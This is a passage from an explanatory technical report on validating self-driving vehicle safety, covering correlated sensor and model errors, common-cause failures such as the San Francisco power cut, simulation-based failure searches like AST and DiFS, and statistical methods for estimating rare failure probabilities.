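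No vote could correct the 4.4%, and an actual vote leaves more errors than that. When the researchers kept only objects that at least half of the five detectors reported, the combination scored 0.559 on a standard accuracy measure, below the 0.588 of the best single detector. Without the fifth detector, which was the weakest alone, the combination scored 0.609.

There is more evidence about language models, which is relevant because engineers may use one model to check another's hazard list. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Unlike the covariance, this rate describes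 only cases in which both models are wrong. It matters for voting because identical wrong answers can form a majority.

That seems to have happened in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of that correlation may be unavoidable, because an event that nobody expected makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

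These studies are good evidence against assuming that two models fail independently just because they have different names or makers. None of the studies compared a camera with a radar, which probably differ more than two models given the same picture.

### Combinations of ordinary features

If a small share of situations causes most of the joint failures, engineers need to find those situations. Many of them contain only familiar elements. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman gives the example of a person holding a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian resting a hand on it, and a car should stop, let them cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and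 stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are combined.

Other clues include a high-visibility vest or visible roadworks, though the works may be round a corner. Three features with two values each make eight combinations. A team can reduce the number of tests with *combinatorial testing*, which selects tests so that every combination of values of any *t* features occurs at least once. For *t* = 2, four tests are enough for these three features.

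| Test | Pole | Clothing | Roadworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fixed | Vest | In view |
| 2 | Fixed | Ordinary | Out of view |
| 3 | Hand-held | Vest | Out of view |
| 4 | Hand-held | Ordinary | In view |

Any two columns of the table contain all four pairs of values, but no row has a worker in ordinary clothes with the roadworks out of view. Suppose the software treats a sign as hand-held only if the pole looks loose and at least one other clue confirms it. This software passes all four tests, but in the missing case it treats the sign as fixed and drives on past the worker.

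The saving grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features with five values each make 9,765,625 combinations but only 1,125 pairs of values. Each test covers 45 of these pairs. Any two features have 25 combinations of values, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. Covering every combination of values for any three features takes at least 125. If a danger like the one in Santa Monica arises only when five ordinary features are all present, the team needs *t* = 5 and at least 3,125 tests, which is possible in a simulator but hardly on a test track.

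Like an ontology, the method can't cover a feature that nobody listed, whatever the value of *t*. It also leaves out the order of events, such as whether the worker turned the sign before or after the car stopped, unless somebody lists that order as a feature.

Testing a combination once isn't enough for a learned component. In the earlier example, both channels missed a person in 1% of runs in the hard situations, so a single test of the right combination would fail to show the joint failure 99 times out of 100. Teams should repeat each test with small changes in position, light and timing, and record each channel's output separately so that they can look for joint failures in conditions where one channel has already missed a person.

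### Looking for common causes

Combinatorial tests vary the scene in front of one car, but some conditions also affect its brakes, its maps and the people who support it. A *common cause* is one condition that makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. To find common causes, a team can take every AND gate in the fault tree and ask what could cause the failures on all its branches at once. The answers below are invented.

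| Condition | Detecting a child | Stopping in time | Getting help from staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy rain as school ends | Water on the camera lens, weak lidar returns | Wet asphalt | Many cars call at once |
| Power cut in the evening | No street lights | Other drivers behave unpredictably at dark signals | Many cars call, and the mobile network fails |
| Faulty map update | Software expects no crossing there | The slow zone is missing | Staff see the same wrong map |

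A register that lists assumptions separately would not capture the kind of rainstorm in the first row. Multiplying three small probabilities in a fault tree would make the combination seem practically impossible, though it may happen several times a year.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when it began deploying its cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

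In a fault tree, a car blocks a junction if it stops to request help *and* nobody answers in time. These events are usually largely unrelated, but the power cut made the cars request help, and the number of requests delayed the answers. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that the mobile network failed, which Waymo's own account leaves out. It also cites 63 reported cases of cars stopped in intersections and says Waymo has about 70 people on duty at any time to help its worldwide fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) puts that fleet at more than 2,500 vehicles. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that a Waymo lawyer called the number of cars that stalled a "trade secret", so it is still unknown.

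A simple queue shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 vehicles share 25 staff, who each take one minute per request. Together they can answer 1,500 requests an hour. If each vehicle sends one request an hour, the staff can easily handle all 1,000. If a power cut raises the rate to 12 per vehicle, 12,000 requests arrive every hour and the backlog grows by 10,500 an hour, reaching 875 after five minutes.

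That growth can't continue for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. With the same invented figures, the queue levels off when about 125 cars are driving and 875 are waiting, each for about 35 minutes. The queue would reach half its final length in three and a half minutes. To keep up with all 12,000 requests, the company would need at least 200 staff instead of 25.

The backlog also matters more during a power cut, because the fire service needs the same streets. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire. The company had said at 4 p.m. that its cars were still serving the city, and it paused the service at 6 p.m. Calling the company, another safeguard, also failed. Futurism's *Emergency Responders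 Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that a city employee spent nearly an hour on hold.

Koopman told Fortune that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. In Junko Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, he also describes it as a common-cause failure of the fleet. Human drivers at dark signals each react slightly differently, but cars with the same software tend to react alike. Even if 98% of 1,000 cars cope, the other 20 may be stuck at the same time. Analysing a single car would not reveal this, because one car waiting a minute for an answer is only a short delay.

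Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they hesitate less at dark signals. This is probably a better fix than hiring more staff, since in the example the staff could keep up again once requests fell below 1.5 per vehicle-hour. But it helps only with power cuts, and only if the information reaches the cars when the mobile network may be down. After gridlock involving Waymo vehicles on 4 July 2026, San Francisco's mayor asked California for standards covering major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

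Koopman proposes a full rehearsal in the city, like the emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. A rehearsal can reveal shared weaknesses that nobody included in a fault tree, such as a wrong telephone number or two services that rely on the same ambulances.

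## Searching for failures in simulation

Combinatorial tests cover combinations of features that engineers have listed, but an accident also depends on how a scene unfolds. A child may hesitate and then run while the detector places her half a metre from her true position. Engineers can't write out all such sequences by hand, so they use an algorithm to search a simulator for ones that end in a collision.

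### Any failure, or the most likely one

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem in terms of a system, its environment, a safety requirement and a sequence of disturbances. In the parked-row example, the system is the car's planning software, the environment is the street, and the requirement is that the car never touches a person. The disturbance sequence *x* contains whatever the search may change at each time step, such as the child's acceleration and the error in her measured position. Engineers use data or expert judgement to define a probability density *p*(*x*), which is higher for more likely sequences.

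*Falsification* is a search for any *x* that makes the system violate the requirement. Such an *x* is often too easy to find. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, causing a collision that no software could avoid. A search for the most likely failure instead looks for the *x* with the highest *p*(*x*) among those that violate the requirement. It would rank a child who steps out at walking pace above one who sprints out at Olympic speed.

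Both searches work much better with a measure of how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and the child. Without one, the algorithm can't distinguish between thousands of safe runs.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program chooses the disturbances, and Lee and colleagues reward it as follows:

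- at each step before the end, log *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the disturbance and *s*ₜ the state of the simulation;
- at the end, a fixed reward if the run has failed;
- at the end, a penalty of *d* if it has not, where *d* is the distance by which it missed.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the total is highest for the most likely sequence.

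AST was developed for aircraft. Lee and colleagues used it to test prototypes of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration was preparing to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They had only a compiled program and could not see its internal state, so their algorithm chose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the simulated pilots flew. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly.

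In 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, the search found a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of them, the system issued a climb instruction to a pilot, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. This finding is useful because it shows how ordinary steps can lead to a near collision when the timing is unlucky.

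We can infer little about real flights from the 18%, since the researchers started from encounters that were likely to end badly. In each of the other 82 encounters, either no near-collision was possible or the algorithm failed to find one, and the results don't show which.

Lee and colleagues also describe a version that runs two systems side by side with the same seeds and looks for failures that occur in only one of them. Engineers can use it to check whether a software update has introduced a failure.

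### Diffusion-based failure sampling

A search that pursues reward tends to settle on one kind of failure and repeat it. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to sample the whole range of failures, each about as often as its probability warrants. Their method, DiFS, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into new examples resembling its training data. It works in these steps:

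1. Draw disturbance sequences from *p*(*x*), simulate them and record how close each came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that separates the most dangerous sequences, for example the worst half, from the rest.
3. Train the diffusion model on the sequences together with their recorded distances.
4. Ask the model for new sequences with distances between the threshold and outright failure.
5. Simulate these and record the distances they actually produce.
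6. Tighten the threshold to the worst part of the new batch, and retrain the model on all sequences so far that are dangerous enough.
7. Repeat from step 4 until the threshold reaches failure.

To check the result, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures for each test problem by random simulation. For a simulated lunar lander, this took two billion runs, or 520 days on one processor core. AST made the lander miss its pad in 91% of runs, but its failures resembled only 3% of the randomly collected ones. DiFS caused failures less often, in 67% of runs, but they resembled 88% of the randomly collected ones.

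### A commercial truck

Researchers had mostly tried these methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) applied both to the planner of Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Torc supported the work, and three of its employees are co-authors.

In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. The search could change only where the truck perceived that vehicle to be. The errors in perceived position followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation along the road of 0.02*x* + 1, where *x* is the distance to the vehicle. If the units are metres, the standard deviation is 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. Before the evaluation, AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 runs.

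| | Plain simulation | AST | DiFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared speed difference at impact | – | 165 | 115 |
| Running time | 26 h 14 min | 5 h 32 min | 3 h 53 min |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |

(DiFS had nine collisions, which is 3.0% of 300 rather than the printed 3.1%.)

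Each method, including its training, took less time than the plain simulation, which found no failures. By contrast, a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of plain simulations, so success on such models had been weak evidence that the methods would work on a commercial planner.

The log-probability of a typical AST collision was about 1,380 lower than that of a typical DiFS collision. If the logarithms are natural and the runs equally long, the errors in the AST collision had a density roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ times lower. Such factors arise easily when small differences multiply over hundreds of steps. Still, AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, and here it found much less likely ones than DiFS did.

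The failures AST found also covered a narrow range. Warner and colleagues condensed 300 of them with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that explain most of the variation, and sorted them into three groups. They then rebuilt a typical error sequence for each group, and these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tried. The sequences also revealed a flaw in the search, because AST had added errors to the right when only an error to the left was needed to cause the collision.

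The researchers class four of the nine DiFS collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. They class the other five as planner failures. Those five are probably the study's most valuable result for an engineer, since they point to something Torc can fix.

The percentages in the table are not failure rates on the road. AST and DiFS search for errors that lead to collisions, so their percentages measure how well the search finds them. In a preliminary test, changing AST's learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 reduced the share of runs with a collision from 96% to 3%, although the truck's software was the same. Turning such results into a failure rate requires weights that correct for how the errors were chosen, as a later section explains. The plain simulation drew its errors from *p*(*x*), but it covers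 only one manoeuvre with an assumed error distribution, and 2,000 runs could easily miss a failure that happens once in 5,000.

### Would a better sensor be safer?

Warner and colleagues treat their distribution of sensor errors as a requirement, and did not measure it from a real sensor. They argue that a sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. A company could then change its sensors without repeating the search. The argument depends on two further assumptions, both of which can fail.

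The log-probability counts each time step separately, which assumes that errors are independent and do not persist. Independent errors largely cancel out. If the truck averages 25 position measurements with independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the average has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres. The chance that it places the other vehicle at least 2 metres too far ahead is then about one in 3.5 million. If each truck's sensor instead has a constant offset drawn from the same distribution as the individual errors, averaging doesn't help, and about one truck in six will have an offset of at least 2 metres in the dangerous direction. Both kinds of sensor meet a requirement that limits only the spread of errors at each moment.

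Real sensors have such offsets. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) models them in a simulation of map-making vehicles. The simulation draws one error per sensor for the whole run, to represent faulty mounting or calibration drift, and adds a new random error to each measurement.

The lunar lander suggests how much this could matter. Delecki and colleagues gave it errors that were random at each step, and it missed the pad in only about one run in 1.8 million. But the failures they found corresponded to constant offsets in its perceived position and orientation, which made it drift. Under a normal distribution, an error of *k* standard deviations lowers the log-probability by *k*²/2, so ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by 5 in total, while a single error of ten standard deviations lowers it by 50. If small errors add up, the most likely way to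 fail is therefore to repeat the same small error. Such repetition is extremely improbable when the noise is independent, but a badly mounted sensor would routinely produce it.

Missed detections can persist too. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) simulate them with separate settings for the share of time an object goes undetected and the length of each gap. A detector that misses a child 10% of the time may lose her for a tenth of a second every second, or for a full second every ten seconds. At 17 mph, the car covers 7.6 metres in that full second, more than the 6.4 metres it needs to stop in the earlier example.

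In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), failing to detect the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27.3% of simulated highway runs. When the vehicle was detected again, the controller treated it as a new object and braked late, much as Uber's software did in Tempe. Deliberate attacks caused these errors, so the figure doesn't show how often such errors would occur in normal driving.

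The argument also assumes that smaller errors are never more dangerous than larger ones. Suppose a planner treats any jump of more than 3 metres in a measured position as a sensor fault and slows down. A 4-metre error would then slow the truck, but a 2-metre error would not. Torc's planner may not work like this, but the researchers tested it as a black box, so they cannot rule this out.

The claim is therefore reasonable as a hypothesis but not as a safety argument. Torc could test it by repeating the search with constant offsets, long gaps in detection and several smaller error sizes. If the truck did no worse in any of these tests, the requirement would be much more convincing.

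### Scenes that models generate

AST and DiFS vary a scenario that engineers have already built, whereas language models can propose the scenario itself. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026) describes a system that does this on a laptop. The simulated robot under test has to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model writes a layout, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. After simulating the result, the software prompts for similar layouts if the robot did badly and for different ones if it did well.

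The researchers generated 512 layouts this way and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran each layout 50 times. The robot completed roughly four-fifths of the runs on random layouts. On the language models' layouts, it completed fewer runs and had more collisions.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the models' layouts usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the maximums allowed, while the random layouts had anywhere from 1 to 20 tiles. A longer course with more obstacles gives the robot more chances to fail, so a fairer baseline would place 10 obstacles and 20 tiles at random. The same difference could explain why the robot typically earned *more* reward on the models' layouts, which puzzled Hodge and colleagues. The robot receives a point for each correct tile, and these layouts had more tiles.

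The models also covered less of the room than random placement did, and some layouts exceeded the 10-obstacle limit stated in the instructions. Their written descriptions are also unreliable. According to the description of one revised layout, a clear corridor near the start would improve reliability. Collisions over the 50 runs fell from 144 to 89, but the number of runs that timed out rose from 2 to 15. Hodge and colleagues recommend using the method alongside random generation, which seems right.

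A *learned world model* goes further and replaces the simulator with a neural network that developers train on recordings to predict what the sensors would register next, given what the vehicle does. In principle, an engineer could ask for a child emerging from a queue of cars and receive matching camera images without anyone building the scene by hand. However, if the recordings contain few such children, the model has little basis for predicting how they move or how they look when half hidden, and convincing images are no evidence that its predictions are correct.

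### Checking that a scene is realistic

A simulated scene can be unrealistic because it could never happen, or because the system would respond differently to the same scene in the real world. A person can often notice the first problem by watching a replay, but detecting the second requires measurements.

Engineers might, for example, place a child-sized dummy between parked vans on a test track, build the same scene in the simulator, and compare the distance at which the detector first reports it. If that distance is 7 metres in simulation and 6 metres on the track, the images may look perfect, but a car that needs 6.4 metres to stop will pass the simulated test and hit the dummy. (These distances are invented.)

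*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) cites an argument that a simulator does not need photorealism if it reproduces the statistics of perception errors well enough. The planner then receives a list of objects with realistic mistakes in it instead of images. *EMPERROR* (2024) trains a model to imitate the mistakes of one particular detector and compares the model's output with what that detector reported. This comparison is direct evidence of realism, but it is bound to be strongest for common mistakes. The detector may miss a child for a full second only a few times in the recordings, even though those cases are the most dangerous for the child.

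Delecki and colleagues showed that DiFS finds the failures that exist in the simulator, which validates the search but does not establish whether the simulator resembles the world. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) likewise compares its generated failures with random simulation, and Warner and colleagues state that they have not explored the gap between simulation and reality. Their collisions are therefore worth investigating, but Torc's engineers would still have to reproduce them with recorded sensor data or on a track before concluding that the truck has these weaknesses on the road.

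### Sorting the failures

A successful search can produce more failures than anyone has time to study. In *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), only 11 of 1,200 simulations ended in failure, and the researchers traced each cause by hand. In one, the software did not detect a pedestrian reliably until half a second before hitting them. If AST had worked as well here as it did on Torc's truck, the same number of runs would have produced more than a thousand collisions.

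Software can do some of the sorting. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score perception errors by how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of them, or how much speed it would lose unnecessarily. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in two public data sets fell below their criticality thresholds. They recommend the scores for screening but warn against replacing full simulation with them, since an error that looks harmless in isolation may cause planning problems later.

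The easiest first check on the failures that remain is whether they are reproducible. Replaying the same seeds should give the same collision, and if it doesn't, the fault may lie in the simulator. The engineers then make small changes to the scenario. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 metres closer or further away, AST's error sequences still caused a collision in every run, so those failures did not depend on one exact position. A collision that disappears when the child starts a centimetre further left is less urgent, though there may be many others like it.

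Judging whether a simulated failure is plausible requires someone who knows the real setting. Some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found required a pilot to steer against the system's instruction before obeying it, which they considered very unlikely. Engineers shouldn't discard such a case immediately, because ordinary sequences may trigger the same weakness. They can check by reducing the unusual behavior step by step and seeing whether the failure still occurs.

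A failure is in scope if it happens within the operational design domain. If it happens outside the domain, for example in deep snow, the engineers still have to ask whether the car would detect that it had left the domain. Waymo's floodwater recall shows why excluding a condition in the domain's written definition is not enough.

It is easy to misjudge whether a failure was avoidable. Suppose the search finds the collision from the earlier stopping-distance example, in which a child appears 5 metres ahead of a car travelling at 17 mph. The car would have to brake at 10.6 m/s² to stop in time. Under the 7 m/s² limit that Warner and colleagues used for the truck, this collision would count as unavoidable, and the team might stop investigating. But at 10 mph, braking at 2.7 m/s² would have been enough. The team should therefore start the calculation before the child appears, when the planner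 could still have chosen a lower speed.

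## Estimating the probability of a rare failure

Once engineers have reproduced a simulated failure and judged it avoidable, they need to know how often it would happen. If the car would collide once in 10,000 passes along a row of parked vehicles, engineers have to fix the problem before the car drives there again. A rate of once in ten billion passes may not justify a software change that could introduce a new fault. Searches such as AST and DiFS do not provide this rate by themselves.

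### The cost of plain simulation

The most direct method is *Monte Carlo* simulation. Engineers draw *N* disturbance sequences from the natural distribution *p*(*x*), simulate them all, and divide the number of failures by *N*. If the true failure probability is *P*, the estimate has a standard error of √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*N*). Dividing this by *P* gives the relative error *e*, so the number of runs needed is

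*N* = (1 − *P*)/(*Pe*²) ≈ 1/(*Pe*²).

Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% requires 10⁸ runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At the speed of the plain simulation of Torc's truck, these runs would take about 150 years on the same equipment.

Too few runs will not give even a rough estimate of a rare failure's probability. With 10,000 runs and a true rate of 10⁻⁶, the estimate will be zero about 99 times out of 100. Otherwise it will be at least 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times too high. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove more generally that the estimate becomes useless if the number of runs does not increase enough as the failure becomes rarer.

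### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and then corrects for having done so. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if sequence *x* leads to a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the average of *I*(*x*) under *p*(*x*), and multiplying and dividing by another density *q*(*x*) leaves it unchanged:

*P* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

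The second integral is an average under *q*(*x*). Engineers can therefore draw their samples from *q*, give each one the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and estimate

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) *w*(*xᵢ*).

If *q* produces a failure a thousand times more often than *p* does, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as *q* can produce every failure that *p* can. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* that the best possible *q* draws only failures, in the same proportions as under *p*. Every sample would then have weight *P*, the probability of failure, so one sample would be enough. Constructing this *q* requires already knowing *P*, but engineers can try to approximate it.

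Suppose that a disturbance *x* follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the system fails if *x* exceeds 5. The probability of failure is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, and estimating it directly with 10% error would take about 3.5 × 10⁸ samples.

Now let *q* be a bell curve of the same width centred at 5, so that about half of the samples are failures. The weight is e^(12.5 − 5*x*), which is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at *x* = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at *x* = 6. The variance of the weighted result for a single sample is about 5.7 times *P*². Reaching 10% error therefore takes 5.7/0.01, or about 570 samples, which is about 600,000 times fewer than before.

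### Failures on the other side

If the system also fails when *x* is below −5, the true probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷. An engineer who doesn't know about these failures and keeps the same sampler will get about 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The apparent error will still be about 10%, because the engineer can calculate it only from the samples, which contain nothing unusual.

The estimate is correct on average only because the sampler could in principle produce a value below −5, which would make the estimate absurdly large. Such a sample has a weight of at least 10¹⁶, but it occurs about once in 10²³ samples, so nobody will ever see one.

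Arief, Huang and colleagues prove a more general version of this result in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2021). As failures become rarer, the true relative error grows exponentially while the error calculated from the samples looks acceptable. At the row of parked cars, a sampler that concentrates on children running out in front of the moving car could miss collisions with children who step into the car's side, and running the sampler for longer would hardly help.

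In the one-dimensional example, the solution is to draw half of the samples around 5 and half around −5, which again takes about 570 samples for 10% error. This requires knowing that there are two groups of failures. A precaution against unknown groups is *defensive importance sampling*, which mixes in some samples from the natural distribution *p*(*x*). If a tenth of the samples come from *p*(*x*), no weight can exceed 10, but the samples are still unlikely to reveal an unknown group. With 570 samples, 57 would come from *p*(*x*), and the chance that any of them fell below −5 would be about one in 60,000.

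### Seeking an upper bound

Because a precise estimate may be much too low, Arief and co-workers aim for an upper bound on the probability. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect samples with any search algorithm and label each one as a failure or safe.
2. Train a neural network to separate the two, then enlarge its failure region until everything left outside is provably safe.
3. Find the most probable point in this region, set aside the part of the region that the point covers, and repeat with the remainder until nothing is left.
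4. Estimate the probability of the whole region by importance sampling, using a mixture of bell curves centred on the points found.

If the enlarged region contains every real failure, its probability is at least the true failure probability, so a poor network can only make this upper bound higher than necessary. The third step ensures that the sampler visits every part of the region, and Arief and colleagues show that this controls the sampling error.

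The second step depends on *orthogonal monotonicity*, which means that raising any input never turns a failure into a safe outcome. If one sample is safe, every case with lower values of all the inputs is therefore safe too. The two-sided example violates this condition because moving from −6 to 0 turns a failure into a safe outcome. An engineer who knew about both sides could treat them separately, but the method is most needed when nobody knows that failures occur on both sides.

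The parked-row case can also violate the condition. A slow child may not reach the car's path before the car passes, a slightly faster one may be hit, and one who runs faster still may get across. The certificate can be trusted only as much as the argument that the condition holds, so that argument should have its own entry in the register of assumptions.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, obtain a bound without this condition. They use a defensive mixture to limit the weights to a maximum *W*. With a confidence of 1 − *β*, the failure probability is then at most

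*Z* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*N* − 1)),

where *Z* is the importance-sampling estimate and *V* the variance of the weighted results. In a test with an adaptive cruise control, the starting conditions were supposed to be safe for a car braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car managed only 3 m/s². The bound approached the true failure probability roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, compared with 1/√*N* for a standard bound from plain simulation. Ten times the precision thus required about ten times as many runs instead of a hundred.

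Because of the last term, the bound requires many runs when failures are very rare. If half of the samples come from the natural distribution, *W* is 2, and at 95% confidence the term alone is about 17/*N*. Certifying a rate below 10⁻⁶ would take more than 17 million runs, even if none of them failed. About 3 million plain runs without a failure would support the same claim. The method can still be useful for more common failures, but requiring this guarantee removes most of the reduction in runs that made importance sampling attractive.

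### The cross-entropy method

In the one-dimensional example it was obvious where to centre the sampler. In a simulator with hundreds of disturbances it isn't, so an algorithm has to find out. The *cross-entropy method* repeatedly adjusts a sampler of a chosen form, such as a bell curve:

1. Draw samples from the current sampler and simulate them.
2. Rank them by how close they came to failure.
3. Set a temporary threshold so that the most dangerous 10% count as failures, but never a stricter threshold than the real one.
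4. Refit the sampler to these cases, weighting each by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and return to the first step until the threshold is the real one.

In the earlier example, with failures only above 5, suppose the sampler starts at the natural centre of 0 and keeps the same width. With plenty of samples in each round, the thresholds are 1.28, 3.04, 4.60 and finally 5, and the centre moves to 1.75, 3.32, 4.80 and 5.19. Four rounds are enough because values above each threshold are only moderately rare under the sampler used in that round.

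If failures also lie below −5, a single bell curve of this width cannot cover both groups. Corso and colleagues therefore train several samplers and weight each case by the average of their densities, which lowers the variance.

### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* does not need a formula for the sampler. At the parked row, it could use the smallest distance between the car and the child:

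1. Draw disturbance sequences from *p*(*x*), simulate them, and record the smallest distance in each run.
2. Choose a distance that the closest 10% of runs fall below, and discard the others.
3. Copy the remaining sequences until there are as many as before. Vary each copy at random in a way that preserves the natural proportions, and reject any change that takes it back above the chosen distance.
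4. Repeat the last two steps with ever smaller distances until the car touches the child.

The failure probability is the product of the shares that passed each stage. Six stages with a share of 0.1 each give 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With *N* independent runs per stage, the squared relative error is about 9/*N* for one stage and 54/*N* for all six. Reaching 10% error would take 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,400 in total, compared with 100 million for direct sampling. In practice it takes more than 32,400, because each copy resembles the sequence it came from until it has gone through several rounds of changes.

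Splitting can also miss a group of failures. Suppose the car swerves around the child and hits a cyclist. If the algorithm measures only the distance to the child, it will discard such runs early because the car stayed well away from her. A better measure would be the distance to the nearest person, but somebody has to think of that before the search starts.

### From near misses to crashes

Fleets and traffic cameras record many near misses for every crash. *Extreme value theory* provides a way to extrapolate from one to the other. For many distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approximately follow a *generalised Pareto distribution*, in which the probability of exceeding the threshold by more than *y* is

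(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

The scale *σ* and the shape *ξ* are fitted to the data. At *ξ* = 0, the formula becomes e^(−*y*/*σ*).

Suppose that a fleet makes a million passes along parked rows, and that in 500 of them the car and a pedestrian cross the same spot less than one second apart. A crash is a gap of zero, which is one second beyond the threshold. If the fit gives *σ* = 0.15 seconds and *ξ* = 0, about one near miss in 790 would be a crash, so the rate is about 0.64 crashes per million passes. If *ξ* is 0.1, the rate is 3.0 per million, and if it is −0.1, the rate is 0.0085. These figures are invented, but the estimate really is this sensitive to *ξ*. With 500 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.045, so the data would barely distinguish 0.1 or −0.1 from zero.

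*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that high-risk near misses make crash estimates more precise without additional crash data. That is true only if near misses and crashes share a mechanism, so that a crash is a more extreme version of the same event. In most near misses at the row of parked cars, the car may have detected the child and stopped just in time. If crashes occur mostly when the detector fails altogether, the distribution of successful stops contains hardly any information about crashes.

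Engineers can partly check this by sorting near misses by cause and fitting each group separately. They can also fit the distribution to the milder cases and see whether it predicts the number of severe ones. Neither check covers a mechanism that has not yet produced a near miss. *Simulating the Unseen* warns that a predictor may do well on surrogate measures and still fail on the rarest cases.

### Neural bridge sampling

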